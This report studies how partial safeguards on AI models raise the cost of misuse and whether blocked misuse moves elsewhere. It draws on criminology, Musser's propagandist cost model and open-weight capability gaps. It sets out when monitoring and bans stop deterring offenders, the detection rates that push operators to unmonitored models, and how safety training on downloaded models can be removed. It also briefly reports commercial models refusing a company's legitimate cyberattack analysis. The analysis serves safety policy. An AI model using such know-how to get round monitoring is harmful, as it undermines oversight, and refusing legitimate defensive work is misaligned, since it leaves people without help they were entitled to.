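# Raising the Cost of AI Misuse: When Partial Safeguards Reduce Harm and When They Displace It

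## Partial barriers to AI misuse and the criminology of opportunity

AI misuse means using an AI system to do harm, for example by writing scam messages, flooding a debate with fake opinions, breaking into computers, or making sexual images of people without their consent. Developers and platforms try to limit it by training models to refuse some requests, capping how much one account can do, checking who their customers are, watching for abuse and closing accounts. Few of these safeguards make misuse impossible. Most make it slower, more expensive or riskier, much as a steering lock does for car theft. Criminologists have studied such partial barriers since the 1970s, and much of their work is about whether a thwarted offender gives up or goes elsewhere.

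Suppose someone wants a chatbot to write a thousand fake political comments, each in a different voice. The chatbot refuses the first request. After some trial and error, it writes a few dozen comments before the account reaches its daily limit. A second account would double the limit, but the provider requires a phone number for it, and a new number costs money. Some days later, when the person has four hundred comments, the provider notices the pattern and closes both accounts. The task was possible at every stage, but the person has spent most of a week on what would otherwise have taken an afternoon, and the provider now knows what they were doing and has their phone number.

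Real attempts to misuse AI do run into partial barriers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned for influence operations, meaning coordinated and usually covert campaigns to shape opinion. One group asked for short comments in bulk, in a colloquial tone and with tight character limits. The other posed as ordinary Americans to complain that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. It also asked for insults aimed at the Chinese dissident Li Ying, which the models refused to write. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so both groups had already got past one barrier before they entered any prompts.

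### Friction and its neighbours

What these obstacles have in common is friction: added effort, delay, expense or risk that makes misuse harder without making it impossible.

Prevention, strictly speaking, makes an act impossible. A developer can prevent outsiders from misusing a model by keeping it entirely private, and may come close to preventing misuse in a narrow field such as virology by removing dangerous material from the training data. Neither approach helps much with fake political comments, because a model that can write a persuasive comment for a real campaigner can write the same comment for someone posing as one.

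Deterrence by punishment works through the threat of a later penalty, usually from a court. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a study for the British Home Office, Felson and Clarke (1998) argue that offenders usually think less about eventual punishment than about the immediate pleasures of the offence and the risk that someone will stop it on the spot. An account ban is a penalty, but it belongs with friction because it takes effect during the offence, by removing the tool the offender is using.

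Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define resilience as how well a society can resist a shock, keep working while it lasts, recover afterwards and adapt. Measures that help society resist act before any harm occurs and overlap with friction. The other measures differ more clearly from friction. A social network that labels fake comments, or a newspaper that corrects a false story, reduces the damage after the misuse has succeeded but barely changes the misuser's costs.

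### How each safeguard adds cost

A refusal comes from the model itself. Developers have people rate the model's answers and then adjust it towards the answers they rated well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also build attacks on the model and train it to withstand them. Nearly all leading models go through this second kind of training, according to Bengio and colleagues, but attackers keep finding new bypasses, which are ways of getting a safeguarded system to do what the safeguard should stop. Finding a bypass takes time and skill. Refusals are particularly weak against influence operations, because the model assesses one request at a time and the harm comes from the pattern across many requests. A single comment about electricity prices looks the same whether a worried resident or a paid operator requested it. OpenAI's models refused to write the personal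 attacks on Li but wrote the data-centre comments.

Automated classifiers are separate programs that screen the request before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it, and block whatever they score as harmful. A wording that gets past the model must also get past the classifier, so the misuser again needs more time and skill. The provider also needs extra computing power to run the classifiers.

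Rate limits cap how much a customer can do in a given period. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a guide for programmers who connect their own software to its models, explains that the limits are meant to stop abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on the company's machines. Limits rise automatically as customers spend more. The lowest paid tier, which opens after $5 of purchases, allows 5,000 requests a minute to the main models, so a thousand short comments would fit within one minute's allowance. A limit that high restrains floods of traffic but does nothing to slow the person in the example, which would take a much lower cap per user. OpenAI advises developers who build products on its models to set that kind of cap, by the day, week or month, and to consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds it.

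Identity and payment checks add expense and the risk of exposure. According to Anthropic's *Why do I need to verify my phone number?*, the company texts a six-digit code to the user's phone and rejects landlines and internet-based numbers. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* describes a lighter rule. An ordinary ChatGPT account needs no phone check, but a customer must pass one before getting a first API key, the credential that lets a program use the models. Each number can be used for at most three verifications, so thirty accounts with API keys require ten numbers. The check is a minor chore for someone who needs one account, but the cost grows with each batch for someone who needs many.

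Some checks ask for a government-issued ID, which ties misuse to a name more firmly than a phone number does. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells users that the company may ask for a copy. Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, to collect an ID and a selfie, and rejects photocopies, student cards and digital licences. TechRadar reported that Anthropic would require ID for "certain capabilities" of its Claude models.

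Providers monitor many accounts and requests for signs of abuse, and issue a ban when they are confident enough. Investigators can also match what a model wrote against what later appeared online, as OpenAI did with posts on X. Banned operators lose their accounts and whatever they spent setting them up. Publicity is a further penalty. OpenAI's account of the data-centre campaign described its operators as probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. Such cases come up regularly. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" called the International Burke Institute. But the people behind banned accounts remain free to open others. *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) concerns a Russian operation that OpenAI had written about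 in October 2024 and whose accounts it was banning a year later.

The last safeguard limits access to vetted users. A developer may release a model in stages, to larger and larger groups, or reserve certain features for customers it has checked. OpenAI suggests that developers consider reserving programmatic access, bulk processing and automated social media posting for trusted customers. An operation that mass-produces fake comments would need those features. An outsider must then pass as a trusted customer, which takes time and preparation and risks exposure. Vetting comes closest of these measures to preventing misuse, at least by the people it turns away.

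### Hosted and open-weight models

Nearly everything on this list depends on where the model runs. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can read, filter, count and cut off the text traffic between the user and the model.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Once someone has downloaded the model, the provider cannot see how they use it, ban their account or limit their usage, and a user with some expertise can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Release is also irreversible. Sites that distribute models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies already saved or posted elsewhere stay in circulation.

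Misusing an open-weight model still requires finding suitable hardware, getting the model running and perhaps undoing its safety training, and many people lack the skill or incentive to do this. But once the weights are released, the provider can no longer add further barriers.

### What criminologists mean by opportunity

For much of its history, criminology looked to childhood, personality and social conditions to explain why some people become offenders. Situational crime prevention instead changes the immediate circumstances of the offence. Ronald Clarke, its main architect, defined it by three features, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms*: its measures target highly specific forms of crime, change the immediate environment in a systematic and lasting way, and make the offence seem harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of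 offenders.

The word "prevention" in the name is used more loosely than in the strict sense above, since few situational measures make the crime impossible. One of the chapter's examples is a clothes shop that hangs its garments with the hooks facing in alternate directions. Like a rate limit, this still lets a thief take one jacket but stops them from grabbing an armful at once, so taking several means standing there for longer.

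The rational choice perspective of Derek Cornish and Clarke is the usual explanation for why so small an obstacle can change someone's mind. It assumes only that offenders act for a purpose and take some account of effort, risk and reward. It allows that they do not weigh every option, often have poor information, and may want excitement or status more than money. Suppose an offence is worth *b* to someone who expects it to involve effort and risk of *c*. That person goes ahead when *b* is greater than *c*. A barrier that adds *f* to the effort and risk stops only those whose *b* lies between *c* and *c* + *f*. A small barrier may therefore stop many people who cared only a little about the offence, but hardly any of those who cared a lot.

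The costs in that sum are the ones the offender perceives. Clarke added "perceived" to his headings on effort and risk in 1997. A monitoring system that users don't know about adds nothing to *c* until it catches one of them, but a rumour of monitoring may add a lot.

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979, holds that a predatory crime requires a likely offender to meet a suitable target with no capable guardian present. The guardian is seldom a police officer, and a neighbour or doorman can fill the role just by being there. Crime can therefore rise when targets multiply or guardians leave, even if there are no more offenders and they are no more motivated.

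Applying this to AI takes some adjustment, because Cohen and Felson had physical meetings in mind and someone who posts fake comments never meets the readers. *Situational crime prevention*, a teaching module on cybercrime from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, classifies internet service providers and the administrators and moderators of online platforms as "place managers", meaning those who control behaviour in a particular setting. The provider of a hosted model fits that description, but nobody has this role when an open-weight model runs on a private computer.

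The second, more important adjustment concerns the difference between tools and targets. In most of the classic studies, the barrier protects the target, such as a car, shop or bus. In AI misuse, the model is usually the tool, and the target is a voter, a bank customer or a company's network. Target hardening means making a particular target physically or technically harder to attack, so the term would describe better defences on the comment page. Safeguards on the model are closer to controls on weapons or spray paint, and a person who cannot get one tool may find another that works on the same target.

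### The five families of techniques

Clarke's list of techniques grew from twelve to sixteen and then, in 2003, to twenty-five. The last expansion responded to criticism from Richard Wortley, who argued that situations can create the wish to offend as well as the opportunity. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, accepted part of this and added a category for provocations, but they held that effort, risk and reward matter for offending in general, while provocations matter mainly for certain people in certain settings. Their scheme has five categories: raise the effort, raise the risk, cut the reward, reduce provocations and remove excuses. The AI safeguards fall mostly into the first two.

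| AI safeguard | Cost it mainly adds | Family | Offline counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Time, skill | Raise effort | "Smart" guns |
| Automated classifier | Time, skill | Raise effort | Baggage screening |
| Rate limit | Time, money | Raise effort, cut reward | Alternating clothes hangers |
| Identity or payment check | Money, exposure | Raise risk, raise effort | Taxi driver IDs |
| Monitoring with bans | Exposure, lost accounts | Raise risk | Security guards |
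| Vetted access | Time, exposure | Raise effort | Electronic card entry |

UNODC points out that one technique can serve several strategies, so several rows could have more entries. The other families also have AI counterparts, though weaker ones. A hidden watermark that lets a platform recognise machine-made images reduces the reward for posting them. Clear usage rules remove the excuse of ignorance. Under provocations, Cornish and Clarke list censoring details of offenders' methods to discourage imitation, and a developer does the same by not disclosing how a bypass works.

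All of this assumes that opportunity helps to cause crime. Felson and Clarke argue that it must, because no offence can happen without the physical means to commit it. This argument is sound, but it shows only that an offender needs some opportunity, not that he needs the particular one a safeguard has removed. Looking back on the early research, Clarke reasoned that if opportunity is a cause, reducing it should reduce crime, but if it only determines when and where crime occurs, reducing it should only produce displacement, the movement of blocked offending to another place, target, method or offender. The same barrier may have both effects, turning some people away and sending others elsewhere.

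The operators whom OpenAI banned in 2026 show how hard this is to predict. OpenAI had earlier reported that China's covert online operations favour Chinese open-weight models run on local machines, where no American company could have refused their requests or banned them. These operators used ChatGPT anyway, and OpenAI could not establish why. For them, as for the person with four hundred comments and two closed accounts, the question is whether a safeguard that makes one AI system harder to misuse reduces the total harm or moves it elsewhere.

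## How much cost a safeguard can impose

A safeguard can cost an offender no more than the tool's advantage over the next-best alternative, such as another model or human labour. Someone who wants a thousand fake comments will put up with a chatbot's refusals, bans and phone checks only while using it still costs less than the alternatives. Once another route costs less, they will switch, and further obstacles on the chatbot will add nothing to their costs.

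Consider again an offender for whom the misuse is worth *b* and costs *c*, and let *c*₂ be the cost of the next-best alternative. If a safeguard adds *f* to the cost, the offender is better off keeping the original method than switching as long as *c* + *f* is less than *c*₂, so an offender who compares costs will bear at most *c*₂ − *c* extra. If *f* exceeds that amount and *b* is greater than *c*₂, the offender switches and the harm continues at cost *c*₂. If *b* lies between *c* and *c*₂, the offender gives up, because the alternative costs more than the result is worth. A close substitute that costs little more than the original method therefore limits both the cost a safeguard can impose and the number of people it can stop.

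### Musser's model of a propagandist's costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) quantifies this argument by comparing the costs of three ways to produce short social media posts in bulk. A propagandist can pay people to write the posts, pay people to prompt a monitored hosted model and review its output, or do the same with an unmonitored open-weight model.

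| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| *L* | Posts a person writes per hour | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| *a* | How many times faster reviewing is than writing | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| *IC* | Inference cost, the price of running the model for one output | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 |
| *P* | Penalty per detection | 0.5 to 2 hours' wages | $6.84 |
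| *p* | Share of outputs that are usable | set by scenario | |
| *d* | Detection rate per output | set by scenario | |

The wages and writing speeds come from job adverts and press reports about two Russian operations, the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z. The review speed comes from studies of programmers who use AI to complete their code. The penalty is Musser's guess at how long a worker needs to get back online after a ban, and Musser says it may be generous.

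A post written by hand costs *w*/*L*, or about 36 cents at the midpoints. A worker with a model gets through *aL* outputs an hour, so each output costs *w*/(*aL*) in wages plus *IC* for the computing. Each output also carries a probability *d* of detection, which would cost the propagandist *P*, so monitoring adds *Pd* on average. Since only a share *p* of the outputs are good enough to post, the cost per usable post is

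(*w*/(*aL*) + *IC* + *Pd*) / *p*

The penalty is inside the brackets because rejected outputs can also expose the propagandist. After each ban, the worker opens another account and the count starts again.

If nobody is monitoring, *Pd* is zero, and the model is worth using once it produces usable text often enough to make up for the time spent reviewing its outputs. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges, and on average a model broke even with human writers when a quarter of its outputs were usable.

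### A campaign of ten million posts

Suppose a propagandist uses a hosted model with *p* = 0.75 for a campaign of ten million posts. At the midpoints, each output costs 6.1 cents in wages and one cent in computing, and dividing by 0.75 gives 9.4 cents per usable post. Human writers cost 36.5 cents per post, so the model saves 27 cents a post, or about $2.7 million over the campaign. If human writers are the only fallback, monitoring can cost the propagandist at most that saving.

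Monitoring reaches the cost ceiling at a detection rate of almost 3%. At that rate, a worker reviewing 90 outputs an hour would lose an account about every 22 minutes and then spend 75 minutes getting back online. At any higher rate, the propagandist would do better to hire writers.

Now add an open-weight model that is slightly worse, with *p* = 0.70. It costs 10.1 cents per usable post, only two-thirds of a cent more than the hosted model, and the ceiling falls to about $67,000 for the whole campaign. The propagandist stays with the hosted model only while

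*Pd* < (*w*/(*aL*) + *IC*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₂

where *p*₁ is the hosted model's share of usable outputs and *p*₂ the open-weight model's. The last fraction is about 7%, so the expected penalty can be no more than 7% of the cost of producing and reviewing an output. That corresponds to a detection rate of about 0.07%, or one ban for every 15 hours of reviewing.

| Detection rate | Cost imposed if the fallback is human writers | Cost imposed if the fallback is an open-weight model |
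|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| 0.1% | $91,000 | $67,000 |
| 1% | $912,000 | $67,000 |
| 3% | $2.7 million | $67,000 |
| 10% | $2.7 million | $67,000 |

Musser describes three ranges of detection rates per output for a propagandist whose only fallback is human writers. Below about 0.1%, monitoring costs the propagandist very little. From 0.1% to 1%, the cost rises by roughly the same dollar amount however good the model is. Somewhere between 1% and 10%, monitoring cancels the saving from using the model, and better detection adds no further cost. Averaged over all the random draws, a model with *p* = 0.75 reaches that point at 4%, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.9% to 12%.

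In *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?*, a plain-language companion article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Musser concedes that a provider would find a 10% detection rate extremely hard to achieve, but suggests that about 1% may be enough to push propagandists towards open-weight models. At the midpoint estimates, propagandists would accept that lower rate only if the hosted model produced usable posts nearly twice as often as the open one.

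Musser's sensitivity analysis gives a much higher ceiling, $740,000, for the same pairing of 0.75 and 0.70. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Musser calculates that an open-weight model 90% as good as the hosted one keeps the ceiling under $250,000. A model at 0.70 is 93% as good as one at 0.75, so its ceiling should be even lower. Averaging the inequality over the full ranges gives about $96,000. The fuller equation in the appendix adds the cost of setting up the open-weight model, but that cost would have to be about $640,000 to explain the difference, and Musser's example is $600. The figure to use is therefore $67,000.

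### What moves the ceiling

Better monitoring raises *d*, and a stricter identity check raises *P* by making each new account harder to open. Only their product matters, so a provider that doubles the penalty needs to catch only half as many outputs for the same effect. Neither measure changes the ceiling. Refusals reduce *p*₁ and are subject to the same ceiling. If refusals cut the hosted model's usable share from 0.75 to 0.70, the propagandist has lost the full $67,000 and would do no worse by switching. The ceiling rises only if the hosted model improves or the alternative gets worse or more expensive.

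Doubling the wage *w* nearly doubles both dollar ceilings but barely changes the detection rates at which the propagandist switches, because Musser measures the penalty in hours of work. The result that very light monitoring is enough to make a propagandist with an open-weight fallback switch therefore doesn't depend on what Russian troll farms paid in 2014.

The size of the campaign matters because a propagandist pays set-up costs only once. Musser's $600 is the price of fine-tuning an open-weight model, or training it further for a particular job. That is negligible over ten million posts, but over a thousand it adds 60 cents to each, which is more than a human writer costs. Someone who wants a thousand comments would therefore fall back on writing them by hand, for about $365 worth of labour, compared with $94 on an unmonitored hosted model. The ceiling for that person is the difference,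 about $270 or 27 cents a post, which is forty times the ceiling per post for the large campaign. At the midpoints, the open-weight model becomes cheaper than human writers only after about 2,300 posts.

Musser also compares the fine-tuned open-weight model with an equally good hosted model whose monitoring catches 0.1% of outputs. The open-weight model is cheaper for campaigns above roughly 130,000 outputs, with a range from 38,000 to 420,000. Operators of small campaigns may rationally stay with a hosted model even when its monitoring adds substantially to their costs.

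This affects who starts running influence operations. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* cites a January 2023 forecast by CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory that generative AI would bring in more actors and more outsourcing. A newcomer for whom a post is worth 20 cents would not pay a human writer 36 cents for it, but would pay 9 cents for one from a model. Monitoring could keep that newcomer out if the hosted model were the only one available, but not if an open-weight model could produce usable posts for 10 cents each.

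### How far the assumptions hold

The ceiling applies to someone who compares costs and takes the cheapest option. Musser is unsure that propagandists do this, and suggests that many may be "satisficers", who settle for something good enough. Analysts in the 2010s expected Russia to use deepfakes widely, but deepfakes remained a minor part of its operations for years after the technology existed. In early 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently by accident, which suggests that their operators were using a monitored service even though open-weight models were available. The operators in China who used ChatGPT in 2026 to write about data centres could also have used open-weight models.

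Some organisations have little reason to economise. Musser notes that a government department that gains status from the size of its staff may not want software that replaces them. People who stick with a familiar tool can end up paying more than the ceiling, since they don't switch when an alternative becomes cheaper. A ban may also make them give up on using a model altogether, for reasons that have little to do with money. Friction on a hosted model may therefore have more effect than a cost calculation would predict, but only while offenders stay attached to that model.

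The model also counts only writing costs. Musser grants in a footnote that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content, so even a steep rise in writing costs may be a small part of a campaign's budget. Press reports put the Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget at about $10 million, and a ceiling of $67,000 is less than 1% of that.

Quality is missing too, and including it would raise the ceiling where the fallback is human writers. Foreign-language mistakes and repeated text give fake accounts away, and language models largely avoid both. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at influencing people. If fluent and varied posts are worth an extra five cents each, the propagandist will accept another five cents of added cost per post before going back to human writers, which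 raises the ceiling by $500,000 over ten million posts. Quality adds much less when the fallback is an open-weight model, because that model is fluent too.

The remaining assumption is that offenders know about the alternatives and can run them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a technically able organisation that could. In July 2026, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, analyse material from a live cyberattack, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The paper also distinguishes how long a comparable open-weight model takes to follow a hosted one from how long a given person takes to switch. A model may have been downloadable for months before a small-time scammer hears of it or finds a machine to run it on.

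Hardware has become less of an obstacle. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. An offender can also pay a company to run an open-weight model, although the company could then monitor the offender's use.

### Prices in 2026

Musser's inputs are now out of date. They include a GPT-4 price of $0.00006 per token (the fragment of a word by which providers bill), at which a short post cost about a quarter of a cent. The upper end of the range for *IC* is ten times that, to allow for propagandists who run their own equipment less efficiently.

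In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the cost of simulated cyberattacks on different models at current prices. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, the same attempt would cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Other comparisons show similar differences. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight model three points behind the hosted leader on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price.

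For short posts, cheap computing has a limited effect on the result because most of the cost is the reviewer's time. Setting *IC* to zero in the worked example raises the ceiling to $2.8 million if the fallback is human writers and lowers it to $58,000 if the fallback is an open-weight model. A price difference between the hosted and open-weight models matters more. If the hosted model still cost a cent per output and the open-weight one half a cent, the open-weight model would be cheaper even without monitoring.

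Automating the review would matter most. If software could pick out the usable posts without a person, neither model's cost would include wages. At a cent per output, the ceiling would then be $3.5 million if the fallback is human writers and less than $10,000 if it is the open-weight model.

### The gap between open-weight and hosted models

The estimate of the difference in quality also needs updating. Researchers usually express it as the number of months since the best hosted models were at the level the best open-weight model has reached now. Epoch AI calculated this for each day from January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and found an average lag of four months. A stricter comparison, which requires the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, gives six months. By early December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot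 AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models for internal use, though offenders can't use those models either.

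Musser's inequality depends on how much more often the hosted model succeeds at the particular task, so a lag in months does not translate directly into a ceiling. On an easy task, two models of very different ability may both succeed nearly every time.

Short posts are such a task. On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 152. Musser used GPT-4 to illustrate a model whose every output is usable. Even GPT-3, a weaker model from 2020, kept to the intended message in 16 of the 18 propaganda articles that researchers had it write for an earlier experiment. If the hosted and the open-weight model both write usable comments almost every time, *p*₁ − *p*₂ and the ceiling are both close to zero. The index measures general ability and doesn't test political comments, so this is an inference, but the margin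 is large. Where the hosted model refuses, as OpenAI's models did when asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, the open-weight model is the better tool, and monitoring the hosted one imposes no cost.

The same goes for some image abuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Stricter safeguards on hosted models do not make this abuse harder or more expensive for offenders who already use open-weight ones.

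The gap can also be small on specialised knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. On questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best hosted model. Mozilla concludes that both kinds of model can handle office and programming tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Most scam messages take far less time than that to write. On longer tasks, Mozilla puts open-weight models about four months behind.

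Hosted models still have a clear lead in cyberattacks. AISI found that open-weight models trailed by four months on narrow technical tasks and by up to seven on long simulated attacks. The gap was six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for October 2026. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on finding and fixing software flaws, puts open-weight models 10 to 14 months behind the first system to find and confirm flaws at a given level. It treats those delays as upper limits and notes that benchmarks suggest about eight months.

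The difference in results can be much larger than the gap in months suggests. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest hosted models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten and the best hosted model in seven out of ten.

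In Musser's inequality, success rates of 0.7 and 0.1 make (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₂ equal to 6, compared with 0.07 in the example of the posts. If an attempt cost the same on both models, the attacker would stay with the hosted one until the expected penalty reached six times the cost of an attempt. At $85 an attempt, that is about $500, which is not a huge sum, but an attack is easier to detect than a fake comment because a single attempt involves a long series of suspicious actions. The hosted models' true advantage is probably smaller, since the testers switched off their outer safeguards, which an ordinary customer would have to get past. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

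Safeguards can impose less cost on an attacker who doesn't need the best tool. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Because an attacker can switch to GLM 5.3, safeguards on a hosted model can add little more to the cost of such an attack than the difference between the hosted model's price and $1,000.

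A safeguard can greatly hinder the most advanced attacks, but only until attackers get comparable models without safeguards. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best hosted models. It put the lag at four to seven months, but cautioned that the measurement doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump in ability that two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

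## Displacement: does blocked misuse move elsewhere?

Musser's propagandist compares prices and switches as soon as another route becomes cheaper. Burglars, car thieves and street dealers have faced similar choices for decades, and criminologists have studied how they responded. Some gave up when a barrier blocked them, while others committed the same offence somewhere else or in another way, which is called displacement. If most blocked misusers of AI are also displaced, tighter safeguards at one provider would mainly change where the misuse happens.

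### Six kinds of displacement

Criminologists usually list five changes an offender can make, and many add a sixth, in which one offender takes another's place.

| What changes | Offline example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A burglar moves to the next estate | A banned user opens an account with another provider |
| Time | A dealer waits until the patrol has gone | A hacker waits for the release of an open-weight model that can do the job |
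| Target | A car thief picks older cars | A propagandist whose model refuses to attack a politician attacks her party |
| Method | A burglar uses the front door once a gate closes the back alley | A propagandist runs an open-weight model or hires writers |
| Crime type | A robber turns to shoplifting | Someone who cannot get malware written sends scam messages |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner | Another contractor takes on a banned firm's client |

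The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for American police, uses "displacement" only for changes that offenders make so they can continue offending. It calls the arrival of new offenders "replacement". Replacement matters for account bans because a ban removes an operator but leaves the client who was paying for the posts, and that client can hire someone else.

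For AI, the rows for place and method overlap. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude has changed place, much like a dealer who changes streets, and can type the same requests there. Moving to a model on their own computer is a change of method.

Displacement can be partial or full. If a safeguard stops 100 scams and 50 extra scams appear elsewhere, half the gain remains. Full displacement would cancel the whole gain. In 1990, Robert Barr and Ken Pease also distinguished displacement by harm. It is benign when the new offences do less harm than the old ones would have done, as when a robber switches to petty theft, and malign when they do more. The Center also counts it as benign if the harm moves away from children or the elderly, or spreads across many people instead of repeatedly hitting the same few victims.

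Displacement is benign if a propagandist has to go back to human writers and so produces fewer posts. If the propagandist instead moves from a hosted model to an open-weight model and posts just as much, a count of fake posts would show no change, but the displacement may be malign because no provider can now detect the operation and warn others about it.

### The hydraulic argument

The pessimistic view is that crime blocked in one place moves elsewhere. This view assumes that the offender stays just as motivated when the barrier goes up, that other opportunities exist, that the offender knows about them, and that switching to one of them is worthwhile. If all four assumptions hold for every offender, a barrier can only move crime, not reduce it.

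The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* rejects two arguments for the premise of fixed motivation. The first is that the urge to offend builds up until it finds an outlet, but *Step 12* finds no evidence of such an urge. The second is that professional criminals and addicts need a certain income from crime. *Step 12* points out that a bank robber who faces better-protected banks can get by on less, as other people do when their income falls.

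The British criminologist Nick Tilley asks what would happen if every existing security measure disappeared. Crime would surely rise, so those measures must be preventing some of it. This is a good argument against the claim that the total amount of crime is constant, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that one more lock, on a street where most doors have none, only sends the burglar next door. Similarly, removing the safeguards from every AI model would almost certainly increase misuse, but it doesn't follow that one provider's stricter refusals reduce overall misuse while other providers' models stay as they are.

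In interviews that Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright published in 1984, only 43% of the burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. The figure does not mean that 43% of prevented burglaries happened elsewhere, because burglars may not do what they tell researchers, and those who give up for the day may try again later. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that burglars are compelled to offend.

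The premise about knowledge also fails for many offenders. People know the areas where they live, work and shop, and the routes between them. In his familiarity decay hypothesis (1993), John Eck proposed that offenders are less likely to take up an opportunity the further it lies from these areas. Offending in an unfamiliar neighbourhood takes more effort, and it is harder to tell who might be watching. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* applies the idea to skills as well, arguing that offenders prefer targets and tactics like those they already know, and that usually only the highly motivated will bother to learn new ones. Police can use this to predict displacement by asking which change would be easiest for offenders.

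Offenders sometimes have no easy alternative. When the authorities closed streets and stepped up policing in Finsbury Park, in London, researchers found little sign that the women selling sex there had moved to other areas. Many had seen it as a relatively easy way to make a living and gave it up when it became harder. In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, and there was no evidence of a rise in other crimes that fraudsters might plausibly have turned to. But in New York, drug dealers had a strong reason to carry on and only a short distance to move, and they responded to special narcotics teams by shifting from the kerb into the foyers of apartment buildings.

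### What evaluations of barriers have found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is the largest collection of evidence on situational measures. It reviews 102 evaluations containing more than 570 checks for displacement or for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which offending also falls beyond the places or targets a measure covers. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%.

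| Type | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Crime type | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 26% is the share of checks that turned up some displacement, not the share of prevented crime that moved. A check counts the same whether a tenth of the crime reappeared or all of it. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each check produced evidence "consistent with" displacement, and many of the original studies had designs too weak to establish whether it had occurred. Only 13 evaluations supplied the figures needed to compare the change in crime nearby with the change where the measure applied. In those, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

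The coverage is also uneven. Nearly half the checks were for displacement to other places, and only 49 were for changes of method, mostly in evaluations that could not measure them reliably. The evidence is therefore thinnest on changes of method, the kind of displacement most relevant to whether blocked users of a hosted model will turn to an open-weight one.

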